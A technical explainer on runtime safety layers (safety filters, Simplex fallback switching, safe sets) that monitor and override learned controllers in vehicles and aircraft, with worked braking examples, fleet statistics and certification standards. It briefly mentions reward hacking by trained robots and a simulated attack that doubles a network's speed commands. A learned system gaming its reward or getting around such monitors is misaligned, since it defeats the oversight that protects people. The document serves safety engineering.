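# Runtime safety assurance for learned behaviour generators in autonomous systems

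## The parts of a runtime safety layer

Runtime safety assurance is a way to keep a vehicle, aircraft or robot out of accidents when nobody can prove that the component choosing its actions is safe. Today that component is often a learned model, such as a neural network that turns camera images into a steering angle, an acceleration or a short trajectory. Engineers leave the model unchanged and place simpler software between it and the actuators (the brakes, motors or control surfaces). While the machine runs, this software checks every proposed action and then passes, corrects or replaces it.

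The approach has several names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls it run time assurance, while *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) calls it a safety filter. The generator is the component that proposes actions, and the safety layer is everything between the generator and the actuators.

The generator can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed the aircraft's state, a map of the terrain and a manoeuvre that would work, and it could act without a model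 of what the pilot was doing or why.

### From sensors to actuators

A machine with a safety layer repeats one loop many times a second. An estimator turns sensor measurements into a state estimate, a list of numbers (positions, speeds, distances to other objects) that can be used to predict what happens next. The generator takes the observations and its task and outputs a proposed action. The monitor uses the state estimate to check whether that action is acceptable. An intervention step then sends the proposed action to the actuators if the monitor accepted it, or a different command if it did not.

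The fallback is a controller or stored plan, held in reserve, that can bring the machine into a safe condition. For a car, this may be full braking. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to circle in clear airspace. The fallback matters even if it never runs. Hsu and colleagues show that, in a broad class of safety layers, the monitor accepts an action only if the fallback could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the fallback works at the start, this rule keeps it workable for as long as the model of the machine remains accurate.

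The safety layer treats the generator as a "black box", meaning that it receives the generator's proposals but not its weights, its training data or any reasoning that led to the proposal. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, writes such a model as a policy that maps past observations and a goal to a distribution over actions, and points out that a high probability under that policy does not certify that an action is safe. For example, a driving model can assign a high probability to accelerating towards an obstacle. The layer cannot take a good reason for an odd action into account, but the safety argument still holds when engineers retrain or replace the generator. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, add the condition that the generator must have no other channel to the actuators. This condition is easy to break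 in real wiring, and the safety argument does not cover a driving model with a second route to the throttle.

### A car that has not crashed yet

One small case can carry most of the theory. A car drives straight towards a stationary obstacle at 10 m/s. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The loop runs every 0.1 s, and the generator, for whatever reason, proposes to accelerate at +2 m/s². Two numbers describe the state: the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v. If a is the acceleration the actuators carry out, then one period later, as long as the car is still moving forward,

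gap: d − 0.1v − 0.005a

speed: v + 0.1a

These two lines are the car's dynamics model. Such a model has the general form xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where x is the state, u the action, w the disturbance and k counts the periods. The disturbance stands for everything the equations cannot predict, such as wind, worn parts or modelling error. Hsu and colleagues note that some model of this form fits any recorded history, because the disturbance can account for any difference between prediction and observation. The model is therefore informative only if the designer puts a bound on w. In the basic version of the car example, w is zero.

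The failure set contains the states the system must never reach. For the car, these are the states where the gap is below zero, so stopping with the bumper just touching still counts as safe.

A monitor that only checks whether an action leads into the failure set at the next step rejects unsafe actions too late. Suppose the gap is 30 m when the generator starts proposing +2 m/s². After one period the car is still about 29 m away, so the monitor accepts. Each check is correct, but the monitor keeps accepting until less than 1.5 m remains. By then the car is travelling at more than 14 m/s and needs over 21 m to stop, so it crashes.

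A state can lie outside the failure set and still make failure unavoidable. Full braking from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), where a is now the braking rate. For this car at 10 m/s, that distance is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m. If the gap is only 8 m, the car has not yet hit anything, but it will strike the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s even with the brakes fully on. Hobbs and colleagues give a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour.

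The monitor therefore needs the safe set, which contains every state from which some controller can avoid the failure set forever. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ v²/10, or equivalently v ≤ √(10d). Hobbs and colleagues derive the same boundary curve for any object whose acceleration is the control input. The set it bounds is the largest possible safe set, because no action can prevent a collision from a state outside it.

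A monitor can keep a system safe for ever by checking only one step ahead, provided it tests whether the next state lies in a safe set and not merely whether it avoids a crash. A safe set is a controlled-invariant set that does not overlap the failure set. A set is controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, at least one available action keeps the next state in the set. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish this from forward invariance, which means that a system whose controller is already fixed stays in the set once it starts there.

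Safe sets vary in size. The states in which the car is parked clear of the obstacle form a safe set, but a layer that enforced it would never let the car move. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that took the motorway off-ramp after failing to find a safe gap in moderately busy traffic. A layer's permissiveness is the freedom it leaves the generator, and much of the difficulty in this field is in increasing permissiveness without giving up the safety guarantee.

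### Switching and correcting

When the monitor rejects a proposal, a switching layer discards it and hands control to the fallback, so the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of accelerating at 2 m/s². The Simplex architecture is the classic design of this type. A correcting layer instead searches for the acceptable action closest to the proposal, usually by minimising the squared difference between the two. For the car, that action might be gentle braking.

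Switching is simpler to build and to check, but it can be rough. If the generator keeps proposing unsafe actions near the edge of the safe set, control may pass back and forth between it and the switching layer several times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and warn that it can wear out actuators and make passengers unhappy. One remedy is to latch the fallback, or leave it in control until some release condition holds. The F-16 system latches its fallback until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

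Correction gives smoother motion than switching, but it requires solving an optimisation problem in every period, and the problem may have no solution, or none that can be found in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned models that act in the physical world, therefore includes a fallback for failed optimisation in its requirements for a safety filter, along with fresh state estimates and corrections that the actuators can deliver. The main requirement for switching is enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and in the changeover. At 10 m/s, each tenth of a second of delay adds a metre to the car's stopping distance.

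### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

When the disturbance can be nonzero, a safety guarantee may be worst-case or probabilistic. A worst-case (or robust) guarantee holds for every sequence of disturbances within the stated bound. A probabilistic guarantee means that, for a given disturbance distribution, the system avoids the failure set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is small.

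Suppose a wet road can cut the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car then needs 12.5 m to stop instead of 10 m. To guarantee safety in the worst case, a designer must treat every gap below 12.5 m as unsafe at that speed, even on dry days. If one failure in a thousand approaches is acceptable, the designer can keep the 10 m threshold as long as braking is weak less often than that.

Probabilistic guarantees differ in how much time they cover. Some cover the whole future, others a fixed horizon or a single step. A per-step guarantee can mislead, because a loop with a period of 0.1 s runs 36,000 times an hour, so a failure probability of one in a million per step permits a failure probability of up to 3.6% per hour. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, often uses an even weaker guarantee, which only limits the expected total cost of violations.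 Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a system can stay within such a limit and still have rare catastrophic failures.

Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but worry about them in driving, where the dangerous events are often those that a statistical assessment gives almost no weight. That concern seems right, but worst-case reasoning has a well-known problem too. If the bound allows other road users to do anything physically possible, hardly any action is acceptable and the vehicle freezes. A narrower bound lets the vehicle move, but the guarantee no longer holds when actual behaviour falls outside that range.

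Every guarantee of either kind is therefore conditional. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives a definition from the engineering body SAE that covers restrictions of place, environment and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. Hsu and colleagues also include the bound or distribution that a designer assumes for the disturbance. For the example car, the domain would include a straight road, a stationary obstacle and brakes that deliver 5 m/s².

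Regulators now use the concept too. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the earlier draft, manufacturers would have to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users a vehicle may meet, according to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should also detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a minimum-risk condition.

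### The perfect filter and why it is rare

In the ideal case, a safety layer does not lower the best performance that a safe controller can reach. For each state in the largest safe set, some actions keep the next state in the set under every allowed disturbance. Hsu and colleagues define a perfect, or least restrictive, filter as one that passes all of these actions unchanged and replaces any other action with one of them. They state that the best performance any safe controller can reach equals the best performance a generator can reach behind this filter, even if the generator is given no information about safety.

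An action outside the collection could carry the system to a state from which no controller can guarantee safety, so a safe controller would never use it. The filter therefore blocks nothing that the best safe controller would do. It also keeps the system in the safe set whatever the generator proposes. One team can therefore design the filter without knowing the task while another optimises the generator without considering collisions.

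Oh and colleagues proved a version of this for reinforcement learning. If a perfect filter exists and every training run starts in the safe set, a learning algorithm that treats the filter as part of its environment never leaves that set and converges to the same long-run reward as the best safe policy. They also tested imperfect filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting anything. A filter that simulated its fallback before accepting each action allowed no violations in five runs per task. A filter that used a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some, but fewer than the two unfiltered baselines had. Rewards with either filter matched or exceeded those of the baselines.

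The result holds only if the generator is optimised with the filter in place. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on filtered reinforcement learning in high-dimensional systems, observes that a fixed policy can be suboptimal once a filter modifies its actions. Separation keeps the system safe even when the generator is badly matched to the filter, but performance can still suffer. For example, if the car's generator learned to drive without the layer, it may keep proposing +2 m/s² at the edge of the safe set, and the ride will be safe but unpleasant.

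The larger obstacle is that a perfect filter can rarely be computed. For the example car, one line of algebra gives the largest safe set. For general nonlinear dynamics, the standard method divides the state space into a grid and works out whether escape is possible from each cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 cells, while six variables give a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. Two cars on a flat road, each with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, have eight.

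Neural networks can approximate the largest safe set in far bigger problems, but without a guarantee, as the violations in Oh and colleagues' experiment illustrate. Designers who need the guarantee usually accept a smaller safe set that they can verify, which prevents the generator from taking some harmless actions.

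## Why assurance moved from the learned controller to a runtime layer

Engineers accept that a runtime layer will block some harmless actions because the older approach, showing that the controller behaves correctly before the system enters service, works badly for learned models. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems company, says civil aviation certification requires engineers to completely specify and verify a component's behaviour before it operates. This is feasible for traditional flight software because programmers give it a finite set of states and expected outcomes. The U.S. Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), an airworthiness advisory, warns that neural networks and similar software typically fail some of the verification criteria for safety-critical programs.

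### Specifying an open road

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) defines an open environment as one containing scenarios that designers did not anticipate and could not practically specify in full. On a public road, for example, pedestrians can step out, drivers can behave erratically, the weather can worsen, and traffic lights can fail, in any combination. Just twenty yes-or-no features of a scene give more than a million combinations.

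Machine learning lets developers supply examples instead of writing a rule for every combination of conditions. But the training data then specify the intended behaviour only implicitly, as Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*. A tester has no document to compare the model with. If the data contain almost no icy junctions, nobody has really decided what the model should do at one.

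A safety layer eases this problem because collision avoidance takes far less description than good driving. For the example car, the designer needs the failure set, the dynamics model and the braking limit, and can leave the rest of driving to the generator. But Hess and colleagues are clear that a safety filter does not replace hazard identification or the definition of the operational design domain. If the designers never considered ice, the car's 10 m threshold is wrong on ice, even if the mathematics behind it is sound.

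### How many miles would be enough?

If nobody can list the scenarios, perhaps enough driving will sample them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out the cost of this idea in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard to meet. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is then e^(−λn). A tester who wants 95% confidence that a vehicle is safer than λ must drive so far that a vehicle with exactly that rate would get through by luck only 5% of the time:

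e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive the required distance. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Newer data hardly change the requirement for driving without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American fatality rate at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives a requirement of 214 to 273 million miles.

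Aviation is harder still, because the target for the most critical systems is about one dangerous failure per billion hours, according to Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues. By the same formula, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. They contrast the target with the 99% accuracy considered excellent in ordinary machine learning. A model that makes a decision every 0.1 s with 99% accuracy makes 360 mistakes an hour. Most of those may be harmless, but the two standards are still very far apart.

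By June 2026 Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel, a distance that looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas (about 180 instead of more than 1,000) and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death (about three instead of 58). *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

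The best argument for statistical fleet evidence is a strong one. The fleet's record includes perception errors, odd road layouts and hazards that no engineer thought to write down. A mathematical proof about a safety layer covers none of these unless its assumptions mention them.

Waymo's mileage does not settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers, even though the total almost exactly matches the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. That calculation requires a record with no fatalities, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category because it has too few miles to detect a significant difference. Its comparison also covers only surface streets, while the national death rate includes freeways. Injury crashes are much easier to study because human drivers in Waymo's areas have one about every 265,000 miles. Less than a million miles without one would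 be enough to show an improvement at 95% confidence.

Kalra and Paddock asked whether a developer could demonstrate safety by driving before release, but Waymo collected most of its evidence after release, while carrying passengers. Waymo treats the figures as a retrospective check. To decide whether a new version may drive, it uses a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable.

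### What survives retraining

Waymo's figures pool many software releases because splitting the miles between them would leave too little data for firm conclusions about any one release. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme, but less helpful for deciding whether to approve next month's release. The formula above assumes a single rate λ, and a retrained model has its own rate. Retraining a network to handle roadworks better, for example, may unintentionally change how it handles cyclists.

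Resetting the mileage count to zero after every update would be too harsh, because a long safe record is evidence about the people and process behind it. How much it supports the new version depends on how the two versions compare. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version met the safety target and 90% confident that the new one is at least as safe. Even if the 5% and 10% doubts never overlap, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the new version meets the target. More miles on the old version cannot raise this minimum above 90%. Going higher requires evidence about the change itself, such as simulation, inspection or new driving.

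Conservative Bayesian inference makes this reasoning more precise. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the unknown failure rate that the evidence supports, rather than choosing a full probability distribution as in ordinary Bayesian inference, and then uses the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to cover the failure rates before and after a software change together, so that the assessor can use partial knowledge of how the two are related.

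*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) argues that even a change of season affects how much past evidence should count. When an autonomous vehicle stays in one city from autumn and winter into spring and summer, the winter miles cannot automatically count in full, because the mix of hazards has changed. The paper uses weather and traffic data to judge how much weight the evidence deserves. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related strategy called confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with a small deployment, which limits the harm a bad version can do, and expands it as safe operation tightens the conservative estimate. For a retrained model, this strategy is probably the most defensible use of fleet evidence.

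Retraining the generator does not invalidate the safety argument for a runtime layer, because the layer treats the generator as a black box, but statistics about the layer carry over less reliably. If the retrained generator proposes unsafe actions ten times as often, the layer has ten times as many chances to fail, and past records of how rarely it had to intervene become misleading.

### Verifying or training the network instead

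Verifying the network itself would avoid the problem of rare events, because a proof covers every input in a stated class, including those no fleet has met. It also needs no second controller that might interrupt a good manoeuvre. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic form of verification, model checking, which explores every possible execution of a discrete model. The checker either confirms that the specification holds or returns a sequence of states that violates it, from which engineers can learn a lot.

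Neural networks are hard to verify because of their size. In many networks, each unit is either active or inactive for a given input, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Verification tools avoid checking most of these patterns individually. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Gap* that some techniques scale well on many benchmark problems and may one day handle many practical controllers, but the computation they need still grows exponentially in the worst case.

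A second difficulty, which faster computers would not remove, is specifying what to prove. "Brake when an obstacle is 10 m ahead" is a statement about objects and distances, but the input to a driving network is an array of pixels. To prove the statement about the network, somebody would have to define which of all possible images show an obstacle 10 m ahead. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends concentrating formal reasoning on components whose correctness people can specify and check independently. Its proposed design pairs a learned controller with a runtime monitor and a verified safe controller. Some verification researchers thus want to apply their proofs to the runtime layer rather than offer an alternative to it.

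The other route is to make training safer by writing safety into the objective that the model learns from. Manganaris and colleagues survey ways to do this with formal specifications. One language they cover, signal temporal logic, gives each run a score for the margin by which it met or broke a rule. If the rule is that the car's gap must always be at least zero, the score is the smallest gap during the run. Stopping 2 m short scores 2, and a crash gives a negative score. A learning algorithm can improve a graded score like this much more easily than a pass-or-fail result.

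Safe training acts on the source of the danger, which is the best argument for it. A generator that rarely proposes anything unsafe needs few interventions and gives a smoother ride. But training rewards good results in the situations that the algorithm sampled, and Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn of reward hacking, where a robot scores highly in a way the designer did not intend. They expect systems trained with safety in mind to perform better in tests, but do not think such training is enough for assurance. The experiments by Oh and colleagues are consistent with this view, since only the learner behind a simulated fallback check avoided every violation.

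### Which part of the risk a safety layer reduces

Industrial safety standards define risk as a combination of how bad a harm would be and how probable it is. They require developers to demonstrate that they have reduced it to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues write the risk from a hazard as a product of four factors:

risk = R(HB) × P(E | HB) × P(C | E) × P(S | C)

R(HB) is the rate of hazardous behaviour, such as how often per hour the generator proposes to accelerate towards something. P(E | HB) is the probability that this behaviour leads to a critical event, for instance because an obstacle is close ahead. P(C | E) is the probability that the system cannot control the event, and P(S | C) is the probability that an uncontrolled event causes severe harm. The product of these four terms must stay below an acceptance criterion that depends on the applicable standards and regulations.

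Suppose, using invented numbers, that the example car's generator behaves hazardously once in 1,000 hours, one in ten of those cases becomes critical, half of the critical events are uncontrollable, and a fifth of the uncontrollable events cause severe harm. The risk is then 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 per hour, or one severe accident per 100,000 hours. Adding a safety layer that loses control of only one critical event in a thousand lowers the third factor from 0.5 to 0.001. This reduces the risk to one severe accident per 50 million hours without any change to the generator.

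The third factor is therefore the main target. A safety filter brings P(C | E) to zero if the designers know the possible disturbances and the system's limits exactly and the state measurements are perfect. Hess and colleagues call this an idealisation, since sensors are noisy and disturbances are only partly known. A layer that acts too late can still reduce the fourth factor. The car that starts braking 8 m from the obstacle hits it at about 4.5 m/s instead of 10 m/s or more.

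P(C | E) is conditional on a critical event, so the layer's average failure rate is the wrong value to use for it. Critical events may cluster in the conditions where the layer fails. If fog hides an obstacle from both the generator and the monitor, the layer may fail in most critical events while working almost perfectly the rest of the time. The layer can also add risk. Full braking for an obstacle that does not exist is hazardous if a lorry is close behind, and a complete analysis includes a separate product for that hazard.

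### What the standards ask

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues report that older safety standards did not recommend AI techniques for safety-critical systems because such techniques are hard to specify and analyse. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, instead recommends formal methods, particularly where the required reliability is high. Newer documents allow for the use of learned components and describe how to contain them. The table draws on Hess and colleagues for the ISO documents and on *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) for the ASTM one.

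| Document | Concern | Bearing on a runtime layer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in road vehicles | Requires a structured safety case; a proved safe set can serve as evidence in it |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from inadequate performance without any fault | Requires developers to look for both known and unknown hazardous scenarios; stresses monitoring and intervention |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Functional safety of AI systems in general | Gives guidance, including a design in which a monitor can switch from the AI to a backup |
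| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Calls for supervisory and limiting logic, possibly with a backup that does not use AI |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Complex functions in aircraft | Recommends how to certify run time assurance; with its predecessor, the first document to do so |

The distinction between the first two rows matters a great deal for learned models because a network can fail to recognise an overturned lorry without having a fault in the usual sense. The processor works, the code is correct, and the network computes exactly what its training produced. ISO 21448 covers this case, in which a part works as built but is still not good enough, whereas ISO 26262 covers the failure of a part.

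A safety layer is not sufficient on its own under any of these documents. The AI-specific ones treat monitoring and backup as parts of a larger process that includes hazard analysis, testing and documentation. Hess and colleagues leave open whether a proved safe set will reduce how much testing assessors demand. It might if one proof can cover a family of similar scenarios, such as every approach to a stationary obstacle at up to 15 m/s.

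### From Air Force studies to a certification argument

Aviation adopted the approach early. The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, and Hobbs and colleagues cite an Air Force Research Laboratory study of run time assurance for complex systems and later applications to a small satellite and a turbofan engine. The F-16's collision-avoidance system has succeeded in operation, although *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* notes that it contains no machine learning. The system is good evidence that a safety layer can rescue an aircraft from an unreliable source of commands, but weaker evidence about layers around neural networks, which can fail more often than pilots and in stranger ways.

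NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration then funded a study of whether a runtime layer could replace part of the usual certification work. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) applied conventional assurance to one version of the automatic landing function in a concept for an electric vertical-takeoff aircraft, and used a runtime layer to supervise the function in another version.

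DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Assured Autonomy, which according to Ellis and colleagues combined formal methods at design time with monitoring during operation. The team that included Collins Aerospace pursued both. In its first demonstration, on a Boeing platform for autonomous taxiing, the team simulated a defect in the learned component, and the runtime monitor intervened and kept the system safe. This was a useful check of the mechanism, but the team knew which defect it had introduced. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a project that aimed to carry out the first flight test of a correcting layer on a full-scale aircraft.

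Rowanhill and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect runtime assurance to an existing rulebook. They asked whether a neural controller behind a correcting safety layer could comply with MIL-HDBK-516C, the handbook of airworthiness criteria for US military aircraft. The handbook's criteria rest on an implicit argument that the aircraft is safe because engineers have verified both the controller and the vehicle. Rowanhill and colleagues replace this with an argument in which engineers verify a simpler set of properties of the controller, a simpler set of properties of the vehicle, and the safety layer itself.

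A review of sections 14 and 15 of the handbook found two criteria that a complex neural network could not easily meet by the listed methods. The argument built for each runs roughly as follows. Every command from the network passes through the runtime layer, which outputs only commands that satisfy the safety constraints. The states that satisfy these constraints form a controlled-invariant set, so the constraints hold for as long as the layer stays in control. That last claim holds only if the barrier functions, which mathematically describe the safe set's edge, are correct and the layer can satisfy all of them at once.

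The argument works better for Criterion 15.2.3 than for Criterion 14.3.3. The first requires a plan to verify all functions of the system, and Rowanhill and colleagues list no limitation there. The second requires an evaluation of whether software contributes to hazards, and the argument satisfies it only for hazards that the layer's constraints rule out. For example, a constraint that keeps an aircraft inside a permitted area does not stop a network from wasting fuel. The exercise also concerned an abstract design, so it shows how an applicant could argue but not whether an airworthiness authority would agree.

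The applicant would still have a lot to prove. The evidence for the barrier functions alone includes validated models of the aircraft, limits on disturbances, known delays, simulations of tracking error and expert review. Hess and colleagues warn that, for a complicated system, certifying the safe set can take as much effort as validating the controller would. For a generator that never changes, that effort could cancel the advantage of using a runtime layer. The advantage seems more likely to hold for a generator that its developers retrain every month, because the proof about the layer remains usable until the vehicle, the hazards or the operating conditions change.

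## Switching to a verified backup controller: the Simplex architecture

Simplex, the classic switching design, requires proofs about a simple fallback controller but none about the generator. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The pupil can drive badly as long as the instructor can still take over in time. Most of the design work goes into deciding how late the fallback can take over and still keep the system safe.

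### Upgrades without downtime

The designers of Simplex intended it for factories and defence systems, not neural networks. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a research department that improved a production process and demonstrated the change on a pilot plant. The main plant never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

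The usual protection against computer failure is to run the same software on several machines and act on the majority's output. This doesn't protect against design errors, because every copy shares them. Voting also makes the software hard to improve. If engineers upgrade a minority of the machines, the new software is always outvoted, but if they upgrade a majority, any bug in it affects how the plant is controlled. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They proposed combining components that behave differently but meet the same basic requirements, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. A new controller could then run the plant while an old, trusted one stood by as a backup.

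In a 2001 article, Sha summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. In the example, a programmer has a fast sorting routine that is too complicated to verify and a bubble sort that is slow but proved correct. A small verified component lets the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item, then checks the order in one pass. For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while bubble sort can take 500 billion. If the check fails or a timer runs out first, bubble sort sorts the list. The answer is therefore always correct, and a bad fast routine can only cause delay.

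Control is harder because a machine cannot take back a command it has carried out, and there may be no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks where a command would lead, and allows it if the fallback could still stabilise the machine afterwards. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

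The sorting example also shows that engineers still have to verify that the fallback works correctly, that it runs on time, and that faults in the generator cannot corrupt it. In control software, the timing requirement can be hard to meet.

### The last moment to switch

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines a fallback's recoverable region as the largest set of non-failure states that the fallback never leaves once it has control. For the example car with full braking as its fallback, this region equals the safe set, d ≥ v²/10. The monitor accepts a proposal only if the next state would still be in the region.

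At 10 m/s, a proposal to accelerate at +2 m/s² for one more period of 0.1 s works out as follows:

distance covered in the period: 0.1 × 10 + 0.005 × 2 = 1.01 m

speed afterwards: 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2 m/s

braking distance from that speed: 10.2² / 10 = 10.40 m

smallest acceptable gap: 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 m

The monitor therefore switches if the obstacle is closer than about 11.4 m, although the car could still stop from 10 m. At a gap of 11.2 m, the generator may hold its speed, because that requires only 11 m, but it may not accelerate.

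Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that checking several steps ahead for a crash cannot replace this rule. However many steps the check covers, one can construct a system in which a crash becomes unavoidable before the check can detect it.

The switching rule can still override safe manoeuvres, because the recoverable region depends on what the fallback can do. If the next lane is empty, a generator that can steer might pass the obstacle safely from 8 m away, but a safety layer whose fallback can only brake takes control well before the vehicle gets that close.

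### A region for a linear system

For most machines the region has no formula as simple as v²/10. The classical solution applies to linear systems, whose state x changes at the rate ẋ = Ax + Bu. The fallback sets the action to u = Kx, where K is a fixed gain matrix, so the system follows ẋ = Fx, where F = A + BK.

The designer looks for a symmetric matrix P such that xᵀPx is positive everywhere except at the target state x = 0, and always decreases under the fallback. This quantity behaves rather like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Its rate of change is xᵀ(FᵀP + PF)x. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, give the standard recipe, which is to choose a matrix Q with xᵀQx positive for every nonzero x and solve

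FᵀP + PF = −Q.

The states where xᵀPx ≤ c form an ellipsoid. Since the quantity only decreases, the fallback can never carry the system out of it.

The ellipsoid must also lie within the machine's physical limits. If a limit has the form aᵀx ≤ b, the largest value of aᵀx inside the ellipsoid is √(c aᵀP⁻¹a), so c can be at most b² / (aᵀP⁻¹a). The designer calculates this bound for every limit and uses the smallest. The designer can also search over P for the ellipsoid with the greatest volume.

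For example, suppose the car has a gentler fallback that parks it 2 m short of the obstacle. Let e be the car's position beyond the parking point, and let the fallback command an acceleration of −e − 2v. If Q is the identity matrix, the solution is

xᵀPx = 1.5e² + ev + 0.5v²,

which decreases at a rate of e² + v². The obstacle requires e ≤ 2 and so allows c up to 4. If acceleration and braking are both limited to 5 m/s², c can only be about 2.8, so that limit decides the size of the ellipsoid. At the parking point the ellipsoid allows speeds up to about 2.4 m/s, whereas full braking could stop the car in the remaining 2 m from about 4.5 m/s. The proof is easy to obtain, but it gives up nearly half the usable speed.

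While the machine runs, the monitor predicts the next state under the generator's proposal and switches to the backup controller if xᵀPx could exceed c. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) measured less than half a microsecond for this calculation on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motorised arm keeps upright. Their generator was a small neural network, and they scaled the ellipsoid so that c = 1.

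Nesti and colleagues' monitor tested only the current state and left out the prediction. They acknowledge that a guarantee needs the prediction, because one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery between two checks. They omitted it because computing time was limited and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true region. The problem never occurred in their experiments, which is encouraging but is not the proof that makes Simplex attractive.

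On their second machine, a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s, the monitor used laser distance measurements instead of an ellipsoid. It limited the speed to 1.5 m/s near an obstacle, 1 m/s when closer and zero when closer still. The researchers found these limits by experiment. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the layer ordered a stop within one 0.1 s period. When they doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack, the layer slowed the rover near the walls and it still finished the course.

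### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, the fallback in classical Simplex keeps control permanently once it takes over. That may suit a factory testing an upgrade, but a delivery robot would never finish its route. The monitor therefore needs a second rule for returning control.

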